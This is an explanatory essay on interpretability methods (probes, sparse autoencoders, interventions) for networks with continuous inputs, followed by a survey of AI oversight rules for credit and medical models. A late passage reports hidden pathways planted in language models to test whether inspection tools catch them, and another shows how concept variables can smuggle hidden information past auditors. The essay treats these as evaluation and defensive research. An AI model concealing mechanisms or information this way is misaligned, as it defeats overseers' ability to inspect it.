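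### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that take continuous inputs and give the right outputs but are disorganized internally. Each network draws a single image. It receives a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the center, and outputs the pixel's color. Because the inputs cover a flat grid, researchers can also display each internal neuron's activation as an image.

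One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked. The software then altered and recombined the networks behind the chosen images, sometimes adding neurons. One line of images led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull's network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to copy the skull by gradient descent.

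The two skulls look the same, but the networks produce them differently. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches, and the symmetry appears only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the mouth or close one eye, while changing one in the trained network distorts the image.

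A network can represent left-right symmetry once, using a neuron that computes a bell curve of the horizontal coordinate x, centered at zero. This neuron has the same value at x = −0.3 and x = 0.3, so if later neurons get their horizontal information only from it, everything they produce is symmetric. A network can also produce a symmetric image by fitting the left and right halves separately. Kumar and colleagues call this second kind of solution a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what could be one rule, and entangled because changing one part disturbs unrelated features. They hypothesize that conventional training for a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, possibly in large models too.

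Both skull networks receive the same coordinates, so the input encoding can't explain why the evolved one is better organized. A possible cause, according to Kumar and colleagues, is that the conventionally trained network had to match a fixed image, whereas Picbreeder set its visitors no goal. The trained network fits the strong form of the claim, because it draws the skull accurately with little interpretable internal structure. But the evolved network shows that continuous inputs don't prevent such structure. Kumar and colleagues also give examples of fractured solutions in language models, which receive tokens. For instance, a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates.

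#### Objections and later experiments

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network is just as organized, but along combinations of neurons instead of single ones. They displayed the main directions of variation in each layer and changed many weights at once in random directions, and the trained network still looked disorganized. It also looked disorganized when they replaced the unusual activation functions of the Picbreeder networks with ReLU. These tests make it unlikely that a simple change of viewpoint would reveal the missing symmetry.

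The comparison also favors the evolved network. The target image came from that network, so a well-organized solution was guaranteed to exist, which might not be true of an ordinary photograph. Picbreeder's users may also have favored networks whose images changed in appealing ways. However, human choices don't seem essential. In Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, AI agents chose the images and also evolved a skull that changed smoothly and was less fractured than one trained by gradient descent.

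The most serious limitation in applying this result to larger models is that each network learned only one image, so nothing in its training data required it to represent what skulls have in common. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might lead a network to represent symmetry once, but they doubt that more data would solve the problem in areas where examples are scarce.

Later experiments suggest that gradient descent can find better-organized solutions under the right conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network and retrained most of its weights. Many of the resulting features were symmetric. They also cut a densely connected network from 5,477 weights to 343 by repeatedly removing neurons whose activation images nearly duplicated those of others. Symmetric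 features appeared again, and the method also worked on images from outside Picbreeder. The best number of layers was different for each image.

Do and colleagues scored each network by changing its weights one at a time and asking a vision-language model whether the image still showed the same object. Networks they cut to the same size with three standard methods scored zero. The score is an imperfect measure of organization, because a weight that has no effect on the image also passes the test.

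In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective instead. They trained a second network to compress the first network's activations, and rewarded the first network for making its activations easy to compress as well as for doing its task. Networks that drew a butterfly developed visibly more regular features. With the same method, a transformer grokked division modulo 97 in about one-twelfth as many steps as with weight decay alone. The extra objective therefore had an effect on both the butterfly networks, which received continuous coordinates, and the transformer, which received discrete tokens.

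The difference in organization also means that two networks with the same outputs can behave very differently after further training. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly trained networks to change part of an image and then change it back. They measured the damage to the rest of the image, which was not in the training data for these changes. Evolved networks suffered much less damage than conventionally trained ones when the change suited their organization, such as opening the skull's mouth.

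### What accompanies interpretable structure

Some networks with continuous inputs contain interpretable structure, and the cyclone feature is the best evidence in this group that such a network uses that structure. The encoding alone does not predict whether researchers will find interpretable structure. Chronos receives binned values and GraphCast receives real numbers, and both contain features that seem to affect their forecasts. The skull networks receive identical inputs, but only one is easy to interpret.

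The variety of the task may matter. GraphCast learned from 40 years of global weather, so a representation of cyclones could be useful for many different storms, while a network that draws one skull can fit each part of the image separately. But GraphCast is also much larger and has a different architecture, so we can't tell from this comparison whether variety, size or architecture is responsible. Comparisons among the small image networks are better controlled. With the input encoding unchanged, wiring, depth, the training objective and how a network reached its solution all affected how organized it was.

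Such structure is probably less common than the published studies make it appear. Researchers are more likely to publish a feature they can explain than a failed search, and a sparse autoencoder gives them thousands of features to choose from. The cyclone feature was one of 4,096, and MacMillan and Ouellette also found features that followed the layout of GraphCast's internal grid instead of the weather. For a fairer estimate, researchers would need to choose the concepts before searching and report every result. Yang and colleagues came closest by testing a defined set of properties across nine models, and found the typical forecast response was less than half of what it should have been.

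## How the input encoding affects probes and other inspection tools

The tool researchers use partly determines what they find in a network. With continuous inputs, a tool may detect relations that existed before training, or miss a quantity because the network stores it along a curve. The necessary checks differ from tool to tool.

### Linear probes

If a network receives continuous inputs, a linear probe may score well without any help from training.

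Suppose a network receives two independent numbers, x and y, each uniform between 0 and 1, and a researcher wants to know whether it computes their product. We can write the product as

xy = x/2 + y/2 − 1/4 + (x − 1/2)(y − 1/2)

The first three terms are linear, so a linear probe on the raw inputs can produce them exactly. The last term averages zero and is uncorrelated with both x and y, so the probe can't predict any of it. A number uniform on an interval of length 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the linear part has a variance of 1/4 × 1/12 + 1/4 × 1/12, or 6/144, and the last term has a variance of 1/12 × 1/12, or 1/144. The probe therefore explains 6/7 of the total variance, an R² of about 0.86, without using a network.

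If the researcher centers both numbers on zero, so that u = x − 1/2 and v = y − 1/2, and probes for uv, only the last term remains and the R² falls to 0. The target has to change along with the inputs, because a probe for xy can undo the shift and still score 6/7. The problem gets worse when the inputs are farther from zero. If x and y lie between 1 and 2, the same calculation gives 54/55, or 0.98. Many measurements, such as blood pressure and body weight, vary around an average well above zero, so raw inputs can account for most of a probe's score on their products.

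With a one-hot code, a probe can still reproduce the same linear part by learning a separate number for each symbol, provided that every symbol appears in its training data. If the researcher leaves some values out, the probe has no basis for predicting a missing one-hot symbol, but it can still handle a missing scalar value. Testing on held-out numbers was therefore a useful check when Kadlčík and colleagues probed number tokens, but it would be a weak one for a network that receives scalars.

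Researchers should therefore run the same probe on the raw inputs. If the probe scores 0.86 on the inputs and 0.90 on the network's activations, the activations let it explain only about 30% of what it could not explain from the inputs.

Probes also need a baseline from an untrained network, because random layers can make even the centered product uv readable to a probe. The product equals ((u + v)² − (u − v)²)/4. Each hidden unit in an untrained ReLU network responds to a random combination of u and v, with a bend at some point, and a probe can add up enough of these responses to approximate both squares.

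Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, measured how strong this effect can be. They passed two continuous variables through 256 fixed random waves and then a small network, and used a probe to try to recover the variables from the network's activations. With about 100 hidden units, the probe's R² was close to 1 for both trained and untrained networks. The force and ellipse scores from the continuous orbit networks lack this untrained baseline.

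Untrained networks can also mislead researchers when the inputs are tokens. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe on a language model with random weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. In *RigidBench* (2026), a test of physics in video models, a random network came close to the trained models for position at one noise level, but the trained models were clearly better at the other noise levels.

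Another common control is to train the probe on shuffled labels, as *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) does for robot models. This shows how much of a score could come from a flexible probe fitting arbitrary labels. It can't replace the other baselines, because a probe for xy on the raw inputs would pass this control, scoring about 0 with shuffled labels and 0.86 with the true ones.

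Kutluozen and colleagues propose stricter tests. One runs the probe in reverse and measures how much of the variation in the activations the quantities explain. In their simulation, the quantities explained about 20% of the variation in an untrained network and 99% in one trained with weight decay, though ordinary probes could not distinguish the two networks. Other tests check whether the quantities account for the main directions of variation, and whether a probe trained in one setting works in another. Six pretrained vision models did better than a random network but fell well short of the ideal.

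The raw-input baseline is still necessary with these tests, since a network that only copies x and y would pass all of them for x and y. A low score is also hard to interpret, because a large network may represent a quantity faithfully but use little of its variation to do so, or encode the quantity along a curve.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders suit concepts that are usually absent, such as cyclones, which don't occur at most points on the globe. Temperature, however, has a value everywhere, and a network may represent it along a curve that no single direction can fully represent.

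*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studied this problem with points on a circle. The autoencoder reconstructs each point by adding positive multiples of its learned directions, and training penalizes the sum of those multiples. With four directions at right angles, a point on one of them needs a multiple of 1, while a point halfway between two adjacent directions needs about 0.71 of each, or 1.41 in total. With eight evenly spaced directions, the largest total needed for an exact reconstruction falls to 1.08, and with 24 it falls to 1.01. The autoencoder can therefore keep reducing the penalty by dividing the circle into smaller arcs, each with its own feature.

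This could use up features that the autoencoder needs for rarer concepts. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an autoencoder with 100 million features learned only 3 million separate concepts, because most of the other features went to a single common curve. They leave open whether this happens in practice. When their artificial points also varied in distance from the center, adding features soon stopped improving the autoencoders.

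Features divide up continuous quantities in language models too, so the effect doesn't require continuous inputs. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line of fixed-width text. The model receives tokens and has to compute how many characters the line already contains. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 followed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions. A linear probe still read the count with an R² of 0.985, so a probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the model stores a quantity along a straight line.

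Ten features covered the curve. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and for most counts two features were active together. A researcher who looked at only one feature might describe it as a detector for the middle of a line and not notice that the features together represent the character count.

The division can be much less tidy. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B. When the input was a year, some features responded to its final digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, while others carried information about the decade. The autoencoders needed many more features to rebuild a curve than the number of dimensions the curve occupied.

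Bhalla and colleagues also built artificial activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. The autoencoders represented these shapes most compactly when about four features could be active at once. When fewer could be active, unrelated features shared the parts of a shape, and when more could be active, many features duplicated one another. They could still recover the shapes by grouping features that were active together or excluded one another. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions did not work in Llama, because features that cover different parts of a curve can point in very different directions. Someone searching for a continuous quantity should therefore plot the responses of many features across the quantity's whole range and study them as a group.

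#### Ordered quantities in other language models

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in three smaller models. They studied the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of code, positions in a table, and the order of magnitude of numbers in text. For bracket depth and table columns, one direction accounted for over 90% of the variation among the average activations. For numbers, it took four or five directions, with no clear order. A linear probe could still partly read the magnitude (R² between 0.54 and 0.69 on new examples).

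The 90% figure doesn't establish that the bracket depths lie in order along a line. In one model, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, while depth 0 stood far apart, and one distant point is enough to put most of the variation in a single direction. For numbers, Bassi and Tomar emphasize that none of the 20 leading autoencoder features rose or fell steadily with magnitude. Most of the features for character count in Claude don't either, because each covers only part of the range, so the erratic responses of the number features are better evidence of disorder.

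Bassi and Tomar tentatively suggest that clean curves form when a single token reveals the quantity. The character count is a counterexample, because it depends on all the text since the last line break. Their interventions tested whether a probe could still read each quantity after an edit, so they don't show whether the models use these quantities.

### Causal interventions

An intervention should change one internal quantity and leave the network in a state that a real input could produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this can fail in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose real activations fill a disc of radius r around zero, and two inputs produce the activations (r, 0) and (0, r). An experimenter who combines the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gets (r, r), which is r√2 from the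 center, outside the disc.

Later layers can respond to such a state in ways they never respond to real inputs. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which adding the average difference between two classes changes the answer as expected. For one input, though, the change comes entirely from a hidden unit that stays at zero for every real input. The edit then works through a different mechanism from the one it appears to confirm.

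Edits are safest when the quantities vary independently. In modular addition, replacing 7 with 30 while keeping 20 gives a pair that could occur in the data. But physical quantities often depend on one another. In the simplified orbits, where all the stars have the same mass, changing the force without changing the position creates a combination that doesn't occur in any orbit.

A better experiment would use stars of different masses and give the network at least three past positions. Two orbits could then share their last two positions but differ in the one before, because the star's pull is different. Replacing the network's representation of the force in one orbit with its representation from the other would leave the network much closer to a natural state.

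Straight-line edits can also move activations outside their natural range. If a quantity lies on a circle, the midpoint between two opposite values is the center, where there may be no real activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of moving Llama 3.1 8B from one weekday to another. The model's preferred answer passed through the days in order when the edits followed a curve fitted to real activations, but jumped between days that were not neighbors when they followed a straight line. Across four tasks, straight-line edits produced outputs that were on average 2.8 times as far from the model's natural outputs as those from edits along the curve.

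The same thing happened in a small network that predicts video frames of a car on a hill. Straight-line edits blurred the car, while edits along the curve moved it smoothly. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar distortion in a language model that predicts numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. Shifting the mean from 300 toward 700 in a straight line made the distribution too wide by the time the mean reached 500.

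A sensible output doesn't prove that an edit kept a network's activations within the range that real inputs produce. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* that language models respond meaningfully to input vectors that lie between two tokens, though no text produces such vectors. Continuous inputs make this easier to check, because an experimenter can enter an intermediate age, for example, and compare the edited activations with the real ones.

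Experimenters can keep edited activations close to natural ones in several ways. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for one character count with the average for another, which changed where Claude broke the line. Experimenters can also move an edited activation back toward nearby real ones. Grant and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural activations while searching for the directions to edit. In a small test, this cut the distance between edited and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing the success rate.

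But checking that an edit stays close to natural activations is not enough. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the researchers knew which successful edits depended on them. They tested whether those edits were farther from natural activations than other successful edits. On a task about pronouns, using distance to the nearest real activation to identify them was right only 21% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, because the edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer.

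Liu and Chen's check on later layers worked better. It kept each unit in those layers within the range it has in real runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. When the pathway pushed units outside their usual ranges, the check correctly identified which mechanism was wrong in 82% to 100% of comparisons. When only the combination of units was unusual, the figure fell to between 39% and 70% in the three larger models. Adapting the check to a network that predicts a value would also require a rule for which predictions count as the same answer.

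### Progress measures

A progress measure tracks a change during training before it shows up in accuracy. Nanda and colleagues could build one for modular addition because they had worked out the Fourier circuit and knew which frequencies to keep or remove. No one has worked out a comparable circuit for the orbit networks, so a researcher wouldn't know which components to track.

The Fourier measure could produce a false alarm with scalar codes. The codes for 0 to 96, listed in order, form a ramp, and about 61% of its variance lies at the lowest frequency. A score for how strongly the input vectors concentrate on a few frequencies would therefore be high before training. With one-hot inputs and random weights, the same score would start low and rise if circles formed.

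A measure can give advance warning only if the structure it tracks forms before accuracy improves. When accuracy on unseen examples rises steadily from the start, there is no delayed jump to predict, but the network may still be learning features. In that case, a flat or diffuse measure, such as the loop scores on MNIST, is weak evidence that no structure is forming.

In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how straight a path a language model's activations follow from one token to the next. When the model had to learn a hidden map from random walks, the paths became straighter as its predictions improved. In tasks where it had to answer questions from a few examples, changes in straightness did not track its success. Researchers should therefore check that a measure detects learning on a similar task with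 the same input encoding before treating it as a warning sign.

Researchers can track changes in the tangent kernel without knowing the network's circuit, whether the inputs are continuous or discrete, but these changes don't reveal what the network is learning.

### What a failed search can mean

If a search finds nothing, the network may not have learned the kind of structure the researcher was looking for. Alternatively, it may have learned that structure in a different form, or the tool may be too weak to detect it.

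| Possible reason | Useful test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak tool | Plant a known variable | The tool misses it |
| Different form | Try nonlinear probes, groups of features and related quantities | Another search succeeds and beats the baselines |
| No learned structure | Compare the network with a fixed-similarity method | The similarities barely changed in training, and the method reproduces the predictions |

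The simplest way to plant a variable is to add a known signal to the recorded activations. The researcher can make the signal follow a curve, weaken it step by step, and note the strength at which the tool stops finding it. A failed search then rules out signals of that shape above that strength.

A more realistic control is a second network with the same inputs and design, but trained to report the variable through an extra output. The orbit network that Christou and colleagues trained to report angular momentum could serve this purpose. Unlike an added signal, the variable would take whatever form training gave it. The extra output might still make the variable easier to find than in the original network, so success on the control doesn't guarantee success on the original.

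Liu and Chen's downstream check was good at finding some planted pathways but unreliable for others, so a test with one planted variable isn't enough. Researchers should plant variables along straight lines, along curves, and in combinations of units that each look normal individually.

The success rate on these controls determines how much a failed search should change our minds. Suppose we think a network has a 50% chance of representing some quantity, and the tool gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the tool finds 90% of planted variables, a failed search lowers the chance to about 10%. If it finds only 40%, the chance is still about 39%.

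To test for structure in another form, researchers need some knowledge of what the network might compute. Gurnee and colleagues at first made little progress when they used probes and interventions to study Claude's line breaks. They later realized they had been probing for different quantities from the ones the model represented cleanly, and autoencoder features helped them find the right ones. For models of physical systems, Internò and colleagues argue that a linear probe should work when the model's activations follow small changes in the system, but that it becomes less accurate when the dynamics are strongly nonlinear. A failed linear probe is therefore weaker evidence when the system is strongly nonlinear.

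Failing to find structure in a network doesn't prove that it learned none. The evidence would be stronger if the network's tangent kernel barely changed during training and a kernel method using the initial kernel could reproduce the network's predictions on new inputs. Training would then have added no features for a tool to find. Matching predictions alone would not be enough, as the two skull networks show.

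## Overseeing medical, financial, scientific and robotic systems

A bank or hospital has to decide whether to use a model even when a search of its internals is inconclusive. Current rules in the European Union and the United States mostly concern data, test results and the people who supervise a system. None of the main rules requires evidence about what a network represents internally.

### What regulators require

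The EU AI Act imposes its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, as the leasing industry body Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). *Article 13*, published by the European Commission, requires the companies that develop high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output. The instructions for use must describe the system's accuracy and known risks and, when appropriate, its input data.

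*Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also watch for automation bias, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes as overtrust in AI outputs. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what can help. A chart of predicted risk against income would be such a tool, and drawing it doesn't require examining the model's activations.

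The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. Standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management, by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated 2026).

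The Act comes closest to a model's internals in its rules on documents and access:

| Provision | What it covers | What it provides about internals |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV | The provider's technical documentation | The system's general logic, its design choices and "the relevance of the different parameters" |
| Annex VII | Assessment by an independent body | Access to the trained model, after all other reasonable checks have proved insufficient |
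| Article 74 | Investigation by a public authority | Access to source code, if it is necessary and other checks are exhausted or insufficient |

The phrase about parameters is so vague that a provider could probably satisfy it without identifying any internal concept. Annex VII gives an assessor access to the weights but does not specify what to look for. It also doesn't normally apply to credit models, because Article 43 lets their providers assess themselves.

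Rejected applicants have a separate right under *Article 86* to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The consumer organization BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without an explanation. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons. Lenders can usually state these in terms of input columns, for example too many missed payments.

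The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced 2011 guidance for US banks. It lists "interpretability measures" as one practical way to check whether a model is conceptually sound, alongside comparison with other models. It does not define these measures, which might include plots of how the output responds to the inputs. The guidance is not enforceable and excludes generative and agentic AI. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, another US bank regulator, also withdrew examination guidance from 1997 on credit-scoring models.

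The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) draft guidance for medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes advice on usability evaluation and a sample model card, which briefly summarizes a model. Neither is evidence about internal representations. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers updates that a manufacturer plans in advance. Retraining could reorganize a network without changing its accuracy, so anyone relying on findings about its internals would have to recheck them after each update.

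Many robots count as machinery, which the EU has moved out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, and that these must apply by 2 August 2028. Systems built solely for scientific research are exempt from the Act, so overseers of research models must set their own standards of evidence.

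The European Union classifies systems by type of data when it approves independent assessors. It has separate codes for structured data, signals and audio, text, and images and video. But a column of incomes and a column of occupation codes both count as structured data, so the classification doesn't separate continuous inputs from discrete ones.

### Oversight through inputs and behavior

If the inputs already contain the relevant structure, an overseer can learn more by examining the columns and testing how the model responds, though each method leaves some questions unanswered.

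| Method | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the inputs | Direct use of an excluded variable | Use of other columns as a substitute for it |
| Sensitivity tests | Large responses to the changes tested | Responses to untested combinations |
| Checking data coverage | The assumption that every case resembles the training data | A false pattern that runs through all the data |
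| Tests outside the training range | A general rule that fails at the tested points | Failures at other points |

Sensitivity tests most often go wrong when the tester changes one input at a time. Suppose a model's output is the product of two inputs, u and v, which each average zero. If both start at their averages, changing either one alone leaves the output at zero, so the tester would wrongly conclude that neither input matters.

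One advantage of continuous inputs is that a test at one value can also cover nearby values, provided someone can prove a limit on how fast the prediction changes. For example, if a predicted risk never changes by more than 0.1 per unit of an input, it can differ by at most 0.02 within 0.2 units of the tested value. Slopes measured at a few points don't establish such a limit, but it can sometimes be derived from the network's weights. Access to the weights is then useful even if no one can interpret them.

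Covering the possible inputs is harder than covering the range of each column. If ten columns are independent and we call a value typical when it lies in the middle 90% of its column, only about 35% of people are typical in all ten. An applicant can also have an ordinary age and an ordinary length of credit history that almost never occur together.

Good coverage doesn't help if the data are misleading. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model trained on pneumonia patients that predicted a lower risk of death for people with asthma. Asthma patients in the data had survived more often because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have put asthma patients in danger. More data from the same hospitals would have strengthened the pattern, and held-out patients from those hospitals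 would have shown it too. The researchers found the problem because they could read how each input affected the predicted risk.

Testing in a new setting can reveal failures that the developer's own tests missed. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a model from the health-records company Epic on patients at a Michigan hospital. The model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, below the 0.76 to 0.83 the company had reported. At the alert threshold studied, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. The test required no access to the model's internals, but it couldn't show how to repair the model.

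### A credit model with eleven columns

Suppose a bank uses a small network to predict whether a borrower will default. The network receives ten numbers: monthly income, monthly debt payments, savings, card balance, card limit, loan amount, loan term, missed payments, years of credit history and months in the current job. It also receives one of 40 occupation codes, each with a learned vector. The bank rescales each numeric column by its mean and standard deviation.

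#### What the encoding supplies

The encoding supplies the order and spacing of the values within each numeric column, so finding income inside the network would not be evidence of learning. But the encoding doesn't relate the columns to each other. Suppose debt payments are spread evenly from 200 to 1,000 and incomes, independently, from 2,000 to 6,000. If each column is standardized, an applicant who pays 500 a month out of an income of 3,500 has a value of −0.43 in both. Those two values don't directly show that the payments take up a seventh of the income.

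#### What the network must derive

Lenders often use the ratio of debt payments to income, which the network would have to compute. A bank knows the true ratio for every applicant, so it is a good variable for checking the network's internals. However, with these ranges, a linear probe on the two raw columns already explains 91% of the variance in the ratio. If a probe on the network's activations explained 98%, it would account for about three-quarters of the remaining variance. A probe on an untrained network might do nearly as well, so the bank would need that comparison too.

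The bank could then swap the network's representations of two applicants' ratios and see whether the predicted risks change as expected. But each applicant's original payments and income would still be represented elsewhere in the network, and no real applicant could have those values together with the swapped ratio.

A behavioral test avoids this problem. An applicant with payments of 500 and an income of 3,500 has the same ratio as one with payments of 800 and an income of 5,600. If the model uses these two columns only through the ratio, it must predict the same risk for both applicants when their other inputs are equal. If the predictions differ, the model uses something more, such as the amount of income left over. The bank could learn most of what it needs to know about the ratio by repeating this test across many applicants, whether or not the network represents the ratio separately.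 Internal inspection is more valuable when no one knows which combination of columns to test.

#### The occupation code

Occupation is the only column where the network has to learn which items are alike, so its vectors are worth inspecting. An auditor might check whether they encode the share of women in each occupation, since the model could use occupation as a substitute for sex. If each vector has eight numbers, a probe fitted to all 40 occupations would explain about 21% of the variance in that share by chance, so the auditor should test the probe on occupations left out of the fit.

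The occupation column is also easy to test from outside. The bank can try all 40 codes for each applicant while keeping the ten numbers fixed, which takes 400,000 predictions for 10,000 applicants. It can't test the numeric columns as completely, because even ten values per column would make ten billion combinations. Trying every code shows how much occupation affects each decision, but not whether the effect reflects job security or the sex of the people who usually do the job. To find out, the bank would need to compare predictions with actual defaults for men and women in the same occupation.

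#### The remaining tests

The bank should also check that extra missed payments never lower the predicted risk, and that the model still works on loans from a later year and on incomes outside the training range. If the bank used TabPFN instead of an ordinary network, it would have to repeat these tests whenever it changed the example rows, because the function TabPFN computes depends on those rows.

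### Choosing an interpretable model instead

Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* that banks and hospitals should avoid relying on explanations of black-box models produced after the fact. Her first argument is about explanations that approximate a complicated model with a simpler one. If the simpler model always agreed with the original, it could replace it, but if they sometimes disagree, the explanation is wrong for some of the people it is meant to help.

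The weighted vote that Biloš and colleagues found in TabPFN v2 illustrates the problem. It sometimes disagrees with the full model, so a bank that used it to explain every decision would sometimes give the wrong reason. Rudin's objection is weaker against causal interventions, which test the original network directly, but the resulting explanation can still be incomplete.

She also argues that when the columns are already meaningful, a simple model is often just as accurate as a complex one. One of her examples uses a few rules about age, sex and previous offenses to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used by US courts. Her argument is close to the idea that the inputs already contain the structure, but she offers it as advice for designers. A large network may add little if ten columns carry most of the useful structure.

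London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues by contrast that well-tested accuracy is more important than an explanation. Doctors have long used effective drugs without knowing how they work, and plausible theories have often led them to use harmful treatments. The asthma example challenges this view because the model would have passed ordinary accuracy tests. Testing the actual decision to send patients home might have caught the error, but only by exposing some of them to the risk.

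A readable model doesn't guarantee better oversight either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suggest that the extra information overwhelmed these participants. This matters for Article 14, which makes understanding a system and catching its errors separate duties.

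#### The cost in accuracy

The evidence on accuracy depends on which models are compared. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) used 20 tables of data to compare common machine-learning methods with additive models, which add up a separate curve for each column. It found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

Tabular foundation models are stronger competitors. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) reported that TabPFN v2 scored 0.939 on classification, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees. But they rescaled the scores so that the best method on each dataset gets 1 and the worst gets 0, which can produce a large gap even when all the methods are within one percentage point of each other. The figures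 show that TabPFN usually does better, but not how many more defaults a bank would correctly predict by using it.

Rudin's claim is therefore plausible for many tables, but too uncertain to take for granted. A bank can fit an additive model and a foundation model to its own past loans and compare how well they predict later ones. If the difference is negligible, the bank has little reason to accept the foundation model, which is harder to interpret.

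### Named variables and discrete bottlenecks

Designers can also keep a neural network but make it base its decisions on variables that people can check. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, where one network predicts named concepts from an image and another makes the final prediction from those concepts alone. For knee X-rays, the concepts included bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint. A doctor who disagrees with a concept can correct it and see how the prediction changes.

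On the X-rays, these models were about as accurate as ordinary networks. On bird species identification, the error rose from about 18% to 24% when the two networks were trained separately, and to about 20% when they were trained together. The loss of accuracy probably depends on whether the named concepts capture all the information the task needs.

#### Hidden information in named variables

Training the two parts together allows the first to pass hidden information to the second. Suppose the first part of a credit model has to report the probability that an applicant's debts are too high. For applicants with excessive debts, it could report 0.90 for men and 0.91 for women, and for those without, 0.10 for men and 0.11 for women. Anyone checking these probabilities would find them accurate, but the second part could read the applicant's sex from the second decimal place.

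Networks can also pass on extra information when training doesn't reward it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to report whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. For other digits, the correct answer to both questions was always no, yet the reported probabilities helped predict whether those digits were odd or even. A variable can therefore contain information that its label doesn't describe.

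Rounding each probability to yes or no would remove the hidden decimals. But five yes-or-no variables allow only 32 different predictions, and two applicants with almost the same debts could end up on opposite sides of a threshold. Larger sets of learned codes allow more precision, but someone then has to work out what each code means. In *Codebook Features* (2023), Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman made language models pass their activations through such codes with only a modest loss of performance. Those models already receive tokens, so the result is weak evidence of how much performance a network that receives measurements would lose.

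#### When the extra step is worthwhile

For the credit model, the bank can calculate the debt ratio with a formula instead of training a network to estimate it. The ratio then depends only on the two columns used to calculate it, and it can stay continuous. Replacing those columns with the ratio would also prevent the model from using them separately, but would remove the difference between a rich and a poor applicant with the same ratio. Learned bottlenecks make more sense for images and sensor signals, where no simple formula gives the variable.

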